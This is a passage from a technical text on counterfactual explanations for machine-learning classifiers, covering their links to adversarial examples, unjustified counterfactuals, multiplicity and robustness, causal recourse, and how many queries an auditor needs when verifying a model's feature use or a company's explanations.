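where f(x) is the model's score, which is zero on the boundary, and w is the vector of weights. The refused applicant with 0.5 in income and 0.5 in savings has a score of −0.3 under the invented lender's simple formula, so the attack adds (0.24, 0.18) and takes her to the same boundary point as her closest counterfactual. Wachter's method, with a target score of zero and squared distance, moves her in the same direction, and its answer approaches DeepFool's as the weight λ on its prediction term grows. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two coincide exactly at one particular weight. The value they give doesn't satisfy their own formula, but the two answers do agree in the limit. They also proved upper bounds on how far apart the methods' outputs can be, and the bounds shrink as the input gets closer to the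 boundary.

Counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks can also solve the same problem when both stay near real data by searching the latent codes of a generative model. For example, the counterfactual method C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial example attack do so if they use the same generator and the user holds no features fixed.

In experiments on census incomes and bail decisions, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much the attack and the counterfactual each changed them, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both methods used gradients or both used a generative model. It fell as low as 0.63 when one used gradients and the other a generative model. The ranking seems to depend more on the type of search than on whether the method is called an explanation or an attack.

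Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in what the changed features mean to a person. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what the correct label would be after the change. If faint noise turns a classifier's "dog" into "ostrich", the picture still shows a dog and the new label is an error. If an added stroke turns a 3 into something that people also read as a 5, the new label is correct. For a loan, nobody can tell by looking whether an applicant with slightly more income and savings would repay, so the counterfactual alone doesn't show whether the lender's new answer reflects a sound pattern or a mistake.

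Adversarial attacks and counterfactual searches differ in the constraints they can handle. In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested both on tables with fixed features, categories and permitted directions of change. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and FAB, mostly returned inputs that changed the class but broke the constraints. On gene-expression data, where every feature is numerical, a method built from a standard attack did better than their own counterfactual search under two of three distance measures.

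### Counterfactuals in isolated pockets

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that copies it everywhere except in one small square, with incomes from 0.48 to 0.52 and savings from 0.60 to 0.64. No past borrower had such figures, and the network approves applications there only because of an accident of training. The refused applicant's closest counterfactual is now just inside the square, at savings of 0.60, a third as far away as before. This counterfactual is valid and sparse, but if she saves 0.65 instead, the lender refuses her again.

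Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual like this one unjustified. A justified counterfactual is one that a continuous path connects to a correctly classified training example of the same class, without crossing the decision boundary on the way. Queries can't test every point of a continuous path, so Laugel and colleagues replace it with a chain of points that all receive the same class, each less than a small distance ε from the next. Their test for pockets around an input works as follows:

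1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly assigns to another class. Its distance from the input sets the radius of a ball around the input.
2. Sample many points uniformly in the ball, query the model on all of them and keep those in the other class.
3. Join kept points that are less than ε apart into clusters. The cluster that contains the training example from step 1 is justified.
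4. Extend the search outwards in shells, each reaching to the next nearest training example of that class. A leftover cluster that links up with one of these examples is justified after all. One that stops growing, or never reaches an example, is unjustified.

If the nearest correctly approved borrower had an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.7, the ball around the refused applicant would have a radius of 0.36, and the pocket would make up about 9% of the approved area inside the ball.

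Laugel and colleagues ran this test on random forests of 200 trees and on one support vector classifier, which has a smoother boundary. They then checked what three explanation methods returned for the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Data set and model | Cases with a pocket nearby | HCLS, justified | Growing Spheres, justified | LORE, justified |
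|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston house prices, support vectors | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Pockets were common, but the methods produced counterfactuals inside them less often than the first column might suggest. On the reoffending data, where four cases in five had a pocket nearby, at least 94% of the counterfactuals were justified, even among the high-risk cases. HCLS did slightly better than Growing Spheres, perhaps because it looks for inputs that the model classifies with high confidence, while Growing Spheres stops at the nearest change of class it finds.

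The test requires the training data and enough samples to fill the ball, which is realistic only with few features. With too few samples it misses small pockets, and with too large an ε it joins separate regions. Some models don't need the test. For example, logistic regression has no pockets because its boundary is flat.

### Plausible or faithful to the model

The pocket at savings of 0.60 is bad advice for an applicant but a useful finding for an auditor. A search that stays near real data would probably miss it. The prototype search described earlier, which headed for an approved applicant at (0.7, 1.1), passes just beside the pocket and crosses the ordinary boundary instead. It produces a more believable applicant, but an auditor who saw only that result would conclude that the network behaves like the old formula.

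Validity can't settle which of the two counterfactuals better describes the model, since the network assigns both to the target class. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) therefore judges a counterfactual by its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model has learned about the distribution of the data. On this view, a counterfactual should look plausible only if the model has learned something plausible. A search that relies on a separate autoencoder to represent the data can break this rule, because the counterfactual's realism may come from the autoencoder rather than the classifier.

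When auditing a model, the counterfactual search should be allowed to produce inputs unlike any in the data and to change features that people can't change, such as race or age, because auditors often want to find out whether the model depends on them. When the goal is to advise an applicant, the search should keep those features fixed and produce counterfactuals that resemble real people.

A flaw away from the data may not be serious. The pocket covers 0.07% of the square of possible applications, and perhaps no honest applicant will ever land in it. But someone who learns where it is can aim for it, and the mix of applicants may change. If the auditor runs both searches and finds that the unrestricted counterfactual is 0.1 away and the data-bound one is 0.3 away, the auditor knows that something odd lies between them and can check how many real cases come near it.

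*Counterfactual Training* (2026) tries to remove the conflict by training models so that their counterfactuals become plausible and actionable. This helps developers but not auditors, who have to examine the model as it is.

### Many counterfactuals for one decision

Even a fixed model has many valid counterfactuals for the same input. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Five changes would get her a loan, and three of them change her gender. One of those three makes her a man and adds €3,000 to her income. Another of the five leaves her gender alone and adds €1,000, a permanent contract and one year of age. A reader who saw only that change would have no reason to suspect that gender affected the decision.

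Counterfactuals for real cases can also vary widely. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely differing counterfactuals that ten algorithms returned for one applicant in an Australian credit data set. Hinns and colleagues point out that even a single algorithm can return substantially different answers when its random seed or settings change, because many of these algorithms search only part of the space.

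Wachter and colleagues thought a diverse set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. Several are better than one for an auditor, but the model may still use a feature that appears in none of them.

Multiplicity also arises between models. Machine learning researchers call the models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set. If L(θ) is the training loss of a model with parameters θ, and θ̂ is the best fit, the set contains every θ with

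L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε

for some small ε. Imagine that past records fit a second formula, 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings − 1, exactly as well as the lender's own. The two formulas approve the same share of applications and disagree on about 12% of them. Under the first, the refused applicant's smallest total change is 0.375 more income. Under the second, it is 0.375 more savings, and the second formula would refuse her if she followed the first one's advice. Neither counterfactual is wrong about its own model, but neither reveals a fact about creditworthiness.

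Counterfactuals for one model in the set often fail on others, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for counterfactuals that work for the whole set. For a linear model they require

θ̂ᵀx′ − √( 2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′ ) ≥ t,

where t is the score needed for approval and H describes how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from the best fit. The square root is the most that any model in an approximate version of the set could take off the score of x′. The counterfactual has to reach t even after that deduction, and Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger ε always puts it further from the applicant.

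Their tests counted a counterfactual as robust only if every model in a group accepted it. On home equity credit data, 83% of the counterfactuals from an earlier robust method, T:Rex, passed when the group consisted of networks retrained with different random seeds. Only 1% passed when the experimenters randomly perturbed the network's weights, and none did when they chose the perturbations adversarially. All of ElliCE's counterfactuals passed all three tests, but they were 3.5 to 5.1 units from the original inputs, compared with about 3 for T:Rex. On German credit data, T:Rex passed at least 97% of the time, so the weakness depends heavily on the data.

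### Retraining and small changes in the input

Suppose the lender refits its formula on new data and now subtracts 1.02 instead of 1. This changes 1.7% of all decisions, but it also invalidates every counterfactual that stopped less than 0.02 past the old boundary. A search for the smallest change is designed to stop that close to the boundary, so most past counterfactuals can fail even when the model's decisions on a test set barely change.

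Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens to small neural networks. They generated counterfactuals for a network and tested them on 200 altered versions of it, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included new random starting weights, resampled training data, a different architecture, some wrong labels and small random changes to the weights. They repeated this for five networks on each of four data sets. The table gives the average share of altered models for which a counterfactual remained valid, followed by its distance from the original input.

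| Data set | Wachter's method | Nearest real example | RobX, balanced setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 67.8%, 1.16 | 94.8%, 1.55 | 99.9%, 1.92 |
| Diabetes | 58.6%, 0.45 | 85.9%, 1.20 | 100.0%, 1.36 |
| Wine quality | 60.2%, 0.31 | 82.0%, 0.72 | 99.9%, 0.80 |
| Home equity credit | 52.1%, 0.44 | 83.1%, 0.86 | 100.0%, 0.96 |

Between a third and a half of the Wachter counterfactuals failed on an altered model. Retraining on resampled data altered more test predictions than any other change to the model, but still only 4.9% on average. RobX accepts a counterfactual only if adding noise to it leaves the model's output stable. Its counterfactuals hardly ever failed, but on three of the data sets they required two to three times as much change to the input as the Wachter ones. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020)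 had also found that counterfactuals that stay near the data require larger changes to the input under one fixed model but are more likely to remain valid when the model changes.

Whether a counterfactual survives changes depends on how firmly the new class holds at that point, not just on its distance from the original input. A distant counterfactual can still lie close to the decision boundary. On the wine data, a method called APΔS produced counterfactuals that were closer than Wachter's (0.24) and still survived 95.7% of the changes.

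Whether a counterfactual stays valid when a model changes depends as much on the kind of change as on the method that produced the counterfactual. APΔS gives a probabilistic guarantee that its counterfactuals will survive small random changes to a network's weights. On the tumour data, they survived 94% of such changes but only 11% of retrainings from new starting weights. The guarantee doesn't cover retraining, which a bank is more likely to do than make small random changes to its model's weights.

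A counterfactual can fail even if the model is not retrained. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes robustness to imperfect execution, where a person slightly misses the recommended values, and robustness to small differences in the input itself. The refused applicant's counterfactual at (0.745, 0.684) has a score of 0.006. If she reaches the income but falls 0.02 short on savings, the lender refuses her.

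Two almost identical applicants can also get very different recommendations, even from a search that always finds the smallest total change. The lender with three voting trees approves anyone with an income above 0.8, or with an income above 0.6 and savings above 0.9. For an applicant with an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.69, the smallest change is to raise income alone by 0.3. If the same applicant had savings of 0.71, the smallest change would be to raise income by 0.1 and savings by 0.19, a total of 0.29.

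This jump can't happen if the approved inputs form a convex region and distance is measured in a straight line. Turbal and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, their robust counterfactual for a linear model moves no further than the input did. They note that the proof doesn't carry over to the inputs of a neural network, where the approved region can be non-convex.

A counterfactual that fails after the model is retrained is still correct evidence about the old model, so an auditor should record which version she queried. But being correct about the old model doesn't help an applicant who spent a year making the changes it suggested.

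### Changing a feature and changing the world

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they compared them to statements about what a person believes. Such statements can be true even if the beliefs are false, and can be made without knowing any causes. This makes counterfactuals easy to compute, but also means they can fail as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactuals inform people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there".

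A search changes each feature independently, but a real action usually affects several. If the refused applicant saved half of any extra income, an income rise of 0.27 would be enough to get the loan, rather than the 0.375 in the sparse counterfactual, because her savings would also rise by 0.14. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose looking for the smallest intervention that would change the decision once its further effects are counted. This requires knowing those effects. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that no one can guarantee a successful recommendation without the full causal model, and a method that succeeds with high probability given only a graph of which features affect which.

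*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists other assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to some action a person can take. Another is that features matter only for the decision at hand, whereas taking a second job to qualify for a loan affects the rest of a person's life. A third is that the model is monotonic, so that exceeding the recommended value never hurts, which is false here because of the pocket at savings of 0.60.

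*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to decide which software engineers to interview. The model scores candidates higher if they have either a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected candidate could get an interview by changing either feature, so both counterfactuals are valid. But a degree makes someone a better engineer, while GitHub activity is mostly a result of already being one. A candidate can install software that posts daily commits automatically, which changes the feature without improving their skill. If many candidates do this, GitHub activity stops predicting skill and the next version of the model ignores it, so the GitHub counterfactual is no longer valid.

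König and colleagues compare ordinary counterfactuals with a method that recommends the cheapest action a for which

P( qualified afterwards | x, do(a) ) ≥ t.

The notation do(a) means that the person actually carries out the action, with all its consequences, and t is the required probability of success. The condition concerns the person's qualification, whereas a counterfactual only has to change the model's prediction. In experiments, ordinary counterfactuals often stopped working once the model had learned from people who followed them, while the method based on qualification kept working across a wide range of settings.

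The GitHub counterfactual is still valid evidence about the model. It shows that the company selects people partly on something they can fake, which an auditor would want to report.

### When a search finds nothing

One valid counterfactual proves that a change of class is possible, but a failed search doesn't prove that it's impossible, even when the zero gradients of tree models didn't cause the failure. The invented lender with ten features approves an application only if all ten are above 0.5. If an applicant has 0.4 on every feature, a search that changes at most nine features at a time will always fail. A search that draws 1,000 applications at random will fail 38% of the time, although the approved region is only 0.1 away on each feature.

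Published results show that counterfactual searches often fail. *NICE* (2021) introduced a search that starts from the nearest real example in the other class, so it always has a valid counterfactual to return. On neural networks, another method found a valid counterfactual in only 32% of cases, and most of the others did so in between 63% and 78%. Since NICE always found one, the other methods were missing counterfactuals that existed.

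A search can also find a valid counterfactual but overstate the distance to the decision boundary. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, the attack-based method returned a valid counterfactual for 93.6% of the tabular cases, but for only 41.1% was it within 5% of the shortest distance that any of the methods found. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) warns that searches without guarantees can overstate the effort a person needs, and can overstate it more for some people than for others. An auditor who finds that refused women are further from approval than refused men should check whether the search is just worse at finding close counterfactuals for women.

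Proving that no counterfactual exists requires ruling out every permitted input. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) does this by translating the model into logical formulas and using a solver to check whether any counterfactual lies within a given distance. A binary search shortens that distance when the solver finds a counterfactual and lengthens it when the solver proves there is none. Ten steps determine the shortest distance to within a thousandth of the full range. But finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, so the time needed can grow very quickly with network size. Pal and colleagues gave exact solvers 60 seconds per case on networks with two to eight layers, and the solvers proved the shortest distance in 3,448 of 5,400 cases. The fast search that Pal and colleagues developed came within 1% of the proven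 distance in 82.7% of those cases, but it doesn't prove that no closer counterfactual exists.

Black-box access is sometimes enough to find out whether a person can reach a counterfactual. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) uses the reachable set, which contains every input a person could get to through permitted changes. If an applicant can change only three yes-or-no features and a job type with four categories, the set has 32 members, and 32 queries show whether the model approves any of them. In other cases, counting can prove that a counterfactual exists. If the reachable set contains 40 people from the data who repaid their loans, and the model wrongly refuses only 30 such people in the whole data set, it must approve at least ten of the 40.

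When features are numerical, the reachable set is infinite and an outsider can only sample it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats the closest counterfactual as a claim that every nearer input has the original input's class, and tests that claim on random inputs. If an auditor of the network with the pocket believed that the refused applicant was 0.3 from the boundary and drew 100 random applications from within that distance, she would miss the pocket 57% of the time. An honest report of a failed search therefore gives the method, the permitted changes and the number of queries, without claiming that a counterfactual is impossible.

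## How many queries an audit needs when explanations are honest

Suppose an auditor queries a lender to find out whether it uses savings in its decisions. Yadav and colleagues asked how many fewer queries an auditor needs if the company attaches an explanation to every answer. They assume that the company is truthful and that the auditor knows the type of model, such as a linear classifier.

Their measure of feature sensitivity uses pairs of inputs that are identical except in the feature under audit. A pair is responsive if the model puts its two members in different classes. The score s(h) of a model h is the probability that a randomly drawn pair is responsive, so a model that ignores the feature scores zero. A procedure is an (ε, δ)-auditor if

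P( it answers "yes" ) ≥ 1 − δ whenever s(h) > ε, and

P( it answers "no" ) = 1 whenever s(h) = 0.

The procedure may miss a sensitive feature with probability δ, but it must never flag a model that ignores the feature. There is no guarantee for scores above zero and up to ε, because any limited number of queries can miss a rare enough dependence.

Yadav and colleagues first released the work as a preprint in 2022 and published a later version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, changing the subtitle to *A Learning-Theoretic Look at Auditing with Explanations*. The conclusions in the later version's abstract are the same as the preprint's.

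### Random pairs

The baseline uses no explanations. The auditor draws random pairs, queries both members of each and answers "yes" if any pair is responsive. If the score is ε, then n pairs all fail with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and pushing this below δ takes about

n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

pairs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is 300 pairs, or 600 queries. The number doesn't depend on how many features the model has or on the shape of its boundary.

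Many sensitive features are much easier to detect. For the invented lender with the simple formula, an auditor might draw a random income and two random savings values. A quarter of such pairs are responsive, so eleven pairs give her a 95% chance of finding one. Detection is much harder for the lender with ten features, which approves only applicants above 0.5 on all of them. A pair that differs in the first feature is responsive only if the other nine are all above 0.5 and the two values fall on either side of 0.5. This happens once in 1,024 pairs, so an auditor who stopped after 300 would miss the dependence about three times in four. She would still have met the guarantee for ε = 0.01, because the feature's score is below 0.01.

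### One counterfactual for a linear model

With counterfactuals, Yadav and colleagues reduce the cost for a linear classifier to a single query. The classifier's score for an input is w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights. The closest point x″ on the boundary minimises ‖x″ − x‖² subject to w·x″ + b = 0. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

x − x″ = λw, with λ = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖².

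The counterfactual x′ lies just past x″ on the same line, so x − x′ is also a multiple of w. The multiple is nonzero because x and x′ are in different classes. A feature therefore changes in the counterfactual exactly when its weight is nonzero. The auditor queries any input and answers "yes" if the feature has changed. She is never wrong, so δ is zero, and she has learned only the direction of w, not its length or b.

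The proof uses straight-line distance. Measuring each feature on a different scale would alter the sizes of the changes but not which of them are zero. Rounding, however, could hide a nonzero change. If the lender also gave a third feature a weight of 0.01, the refused applicant's counterfactual would change that feature by 0.003, and a letter quoting two decimal places would show no change. This error would matter little, since Yadav and colleagues also prove that the score is at most a constant times the size of the weight.

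A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires every feature to vary continuously, while auditors are often most interested in yes-or-no features such as sex. Suppose the lender gave sex a weight of 0.1. The refused applicant is 0.3 short of approval. Changing her sex would move her a distance of 1 and add at most 0.1 to her score, so her closest possible counterfactual changes only income and savings. The one-query auditor would conclude that the lender ignores sex. The theorem avoids this by allowing the counterfactual to be any point in the space, including one with a sex of 0.03, but a company's software would normally return only real categories.

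The count of one query also leaves out the predictions needed to compute the explanation, which the company makes. An outside auditor who runs Alibi has to make them as queries. With the default settings, twelve numerical features and black-box access, `CounterfactualProto` can take 10,000 gradient steps, each needing at least 24 predictions. That is at least 240,000 queries for one counterfactual, compared with 600 for the random pairs, and the counterfactual may not be the closest one.

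### Boundaries that bend

If the boundary isn't flat, a feature that has no effect where the counterfactual crosses the boundary may matter elsewhere. For example, with the lender that uses three voting trees, the closest counterfactual for the applicant whose income and savings are both 0.5 raises only income. But savings determine the outcome for anyone with an income between 0.6 and 0.8.

Only the "no" can be wrong. Suppose that x′ is the exact closest counterfactual to x and that the two differ in savings. Resetting the savings in x′ to their value in x produces an input closer to x. This input must have the same class as x, because no input closer than x′ has a different class. It differs from x′ only in savings, and x′ has the other class, so the two are a responsive pair. The argument holds for a boundary of any shape and for both categorical and numerical features.

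Counterfactuals can therefore still save queries when one isn't enough to detect a dependence. For the three trees, the closest counterfactual changes savings for about 23% of refused applicants, so twelve counterfactuals for randomly chosen refusals give a 95% chance of detecting the dependence on savings. Only 6.4% of random pairs are responsive, so the same chance would take 46 pairs, or 92 queries. The reduction is much larger for the lender with ten features. Nearly every random applicant is refused, and the closest counterfactual raises every feature that is at or below 0.5, so half of all counterfactuals reveal the dependence on the first feature. Five counterfactuals are very likely to be enough, compared with about 3,000 random pairs.

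Alibi's counterfactuals only approximate the closest points, and they can mislead about which features matter. The L₁ term can leave a feature unchanged even though it has substantial weight, as happened to savings in the search for the smallest total change. The prototype term can change a feature the classifier ignores. If a lender considers only income, but its approved customers also tend to have high savings, a search that moves toward a typical approved customer will raise both.

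The auditor can expose the second error with one more query, by resetting savings in the counterfactual. No single query can correct the first error, because she cannot reset a feature that did not change.

### What anchors add

An anchor gives the auditor a whole region of points with the same class as her query. Yadav and colleagues use this to learn a linear model faster. Their procedure uses an ellipsoid to approximate the set of weight vectors that fit the answers so far, and chooses the next query to cut that set roughly in half. After each answer, it also samples points from the anchor and adds them as labelled examples without using extra queries. Once it has estimated the weights closely enough, it checks whether the audited feature's weight is near zero.

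In the worst case, the extra points teach it nothing. The proof considers classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin and anchors with perfect precision. If the anchor for x is the ray of points λx with λ > 0, every classifier that labels x correctly also labels the whole ray correctly, so the anchor eliminates no candidate. The number of queries is then

O( d log(2c/ε) ),

where d is the number of features and c is a constant that depends on d. This is the same order as learning the model without explanations.

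The ray is an extreme case. It isn't a box, as the paper requires anchors to be, and a search that maximises coverage would not choose it because it has practically no coverage. But a very small box around the input, or a box that extends only away from the boundary, would be almost as uninformative.

Yadav and colleagues also tested what they call typical anchors on three data sets. On the Adult census data, where the audited feature was gender, the procedure reached a lower error in the estimated weights with anchors than without them, using fewer than half as many queries. They argue that the audit also needs fewer queries with anchors, because it works by learning the weights.

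The experimenters made each of these anchors by drawing a box of fixed volume around the query, not by running the anchor algorithm. They then took up to 30 points from the box with the same label as the query, which required knowing how the model labelled the inside of the box. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor learns a linear model faster when each query comes with up to 30 labelled examples that don't count as queries, but it doesn't show how much a real anchor would help.

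Real anchors vary widely in size. *Explainability in action* reports their average coverage on several health data sets at a precision threshold of 0.95. Coverage was 24% for data on caesarean births, where rules averaged about three conditions, and 1% for data on diabetic eye disease, where they averaged about fourteen. Boxes of one fixed volume can't represent both. Real anchors also allow exceptions, so some of the free examples would have the wrong label, and the procedure has no step for handling these errors.

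### Paths through a decision tree

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use a different explanation, the path of comparisons that leads to the prediction. A path resembles an anchor without exceptions, since every input that satisfies its conditions reaches the same leaf. It also shows which features the tree compared. If the audited feature isn't among them, the auditor changes the input to break one of the conditions and explore another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were far lower.

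| Data set | Tree depth | Nodes | Mean queries with paths | Mean queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 9 | 383 | 2 | 13 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The comparison somewhat favours the paths over random testing. The auditor answers "yes" as soon as a path includes the feature, but a tree can split on a feature and give the same class on both sides. Random testing stops only when it finds an actual change of class.

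Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy for any finite set of candidate models. The auditor discards every candidate that disagrees with the answers or explanations received so far, and stops when all the remaining ones agree on whether the feature matters, which may happen long before she knows the model. Any method that learns a model exactly can also audit it, so Khouna and colleagues' method for exactly recovering tree ensembles would also determine feature sensitivity, though it would take many more queries.

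### Finding features nobody suspected

All these procedures require the auditor to name a feature first. When the input is a photograph or a text, the auditor may not know which feature to name, and a counterfactual can suggest one.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, examined a model that classifies photographs of railway cars as freight or passenger. They took 6,144 directions in an image model's internal representation, each standing for some visual property, and used an image generator to show how a photograph would look after a move along one of them. They ranked the directions by how many of the edited photographs changed the classifier's answer. A direction labelled "bin", which alters the body of the car and is therefore legitimate evidence, ranked above graffiti, a shortcut known from earlier work,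 and "tracks", a new shortcut with 40 confirmed changes of class.

The edited pictures also corrected the label, showing that the property was a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture. Looking for the direction most active in these photographs had produced "trains", which doesn't show how the classifier tells the two types apart. Retraining against the tracks shortcut raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, so the shortcut was real but had lowered accuracy only slightly.

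Experts still have to interpret the images, and their time can be scarcer than queries. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited classifiers of skin conditions by combining generated images with medical experts' judgement. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists reviewed 114 image sequences and recorded the tissue features they saw at the start and end of each.

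*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a generated counterfactual image reflects the classifier's boundary, the generator's model of a normal image, or an accident of the search.

### Editing one property at a time

Once an auditor suspects that a classifier relies on a particular feature, she can go back to testing pairs. For images, she needs a generator to produce the second image in each pair. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used this method on classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. X-rays of very ill patients are more often taken from the front, with the patient lying down, so a classifier can learn to respond to the view instead of the fluid. They trained ten classifiers on data with increasing amounts of this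 bias, then generated the same patient's X-ray from the other view.

The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no added bias to 47% with the most. The area under the ROC curve on real images, a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it would not have revealed the bias. A single changed prediction is weak evidence of bias because some edits may have added or removed fluid. In tests of the generator, a reference classifier found the original fluid status in only about 73% of the images with a changed view. The rise across the ten classifiers is stronger evidence, because the same kind of edit changed more predictions as the bias increased.

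*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole sequence for text. It tests classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposes superficial cues and writes a small program to detect each one. *UNMASK* keeps the cues that statistical tests associate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove a cue without changing the right answer, and the classifier processes both versions. A cue counts as used if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label.

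The language model BERT used nine of ten cues that passed the statistical tests, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when it was present. An auditor who had examined only the training data would have wrongly concluded that both models used this cue. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the right answer. When several cues occurred together, the program removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

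None of these audits uses anchors. The theorems' guarantees also don't apply to the audits, because nobody knows the classifier's form in advance and the edits are imperfect.

### Direct tests on tables

An auditor doesn't need a generator for tabular data, because they can overwrite a column directly. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes doing this with two queries per decision. The first scores the candidate as submitted, and the second scores the same candidate with sex, race and age set to the values of the most favoured group. If the decision changes, the audit flags it and sends it for human review.

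On the Adult data, where a predicted high income stood in for advancing to the next stage of hiring, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes found 55% of the harmed candidates. Choosing cases by group membership found 6%. But a candidate counted as harmed if the second query reversed a rejection, so the evaluation uses the method's own test for harm. The result shows that the ranking finds these cases efficiently, but not that it finds discrimination by an independent standard.

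Overwriting a column also misses proxies that the auditor didn't list, as Barach acknowledges. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) similarly objects to changing only the protected attribute, because many other features are correlated with it. It instead compares each applicant with a real person from the other group whose finances are similar. This is closer to what a court might ask, but the two people differ in more than one feature, so a difference in outcome no longer shows which feature the model used.

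The random-pair formula also helps interpret tests that find no effect. *HullProbe* (2026), which alters parts of ship photographs to measure how much classifiers rely on the hull, notes that a null result is only as strong as the test's power. It also warns against testing each model only on images it classified correctly, because the models are then tested on different images, and it repeats the comparison on a fixed set of 104 images. If an auditor tried one edit on each of 104 randomly chosen images and no class changed, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that the edit changes the class at most about 2.8% of the time.

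## Checking explanations that come from the party under audit

The savings in queries described so far depend on the company being truthful. An auditor who runs Alibi herself chooses the method, the settings and the reference data. If the lender sends her explanations instead, the lender makes those choices. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, point out that a company in this position can give explanations that make its model look better than it is.

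The auditor's checks depend first on whether the predictions are genuine. According to Yadav and colleagues, she can't detect whether a company answers all her queries with a different model from the one it uses on customers. They suggest that the company give its model to a trusted third party, who then answers the queries. An auditor who already has some real decisions, such as letters to past applicants, can at least compare them with the answers she gets. The checks that follow assume that the predictions are genuine and only the explanations are in doubt.

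### Re-estimating an anchor's precision

To check an anchor's stated precision, the auditor draws fresh inputs that satisfy the rule, queries the model on them and counts how many get the same prediction. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of this estimate. If p is the true precision and p̂ is the estimate from n samples, then

P( |p − p̂| ≥ Δ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Δ²n).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 740. This number doesn't depend on the kind of model or the number of features.

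Large misstatements take fewer samples to detect. Suppose the invented lender claims a precision of 0.95 for the rule "income at most 0.75", whose true precision is 0.77. With about 230 samples, the estimate is within 0.09 of the true precision with 95% confidence, which is enough to reject the claim. A discrepancy of a few hundredths is weak evidence of dishonesty, because Alibi's acceptance test accepts some rules whose true precision is somewhat below the threshold.

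The auditor and the company also have to agree on the distribution of inputs before the check. An anchor's precision depends on the reference data, so an auditor who samples from different data may get a different figure even if the company reported its own honestly. If only the company holds suitable data, the auditor can't check the figure independently.

Coverage is easier to verify because it doesn't depend on the model. The auditor can draw inputs from the agreed distribution and count how many satisfy the rule, without querying the model. Yadav and colleagues also suggest calculating the volume of the box when every feature has a limited range. Volume equals coverage only if the inputs are evenly spread, as they are for the invented lender.

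Checking many anchors takes many queries. If the auditor wants 95% confidence that her estimates for a hundred anchors are all within 0.05 of the true values, she needs about 1,660 samples for each, or 166,000 queries. A random spot check is more practical. If a tenth of the company's anchors are false, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one false anchor, and checking those 29 at 740 samples each takes about 21,500 queries.

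### Checking a counterfactual

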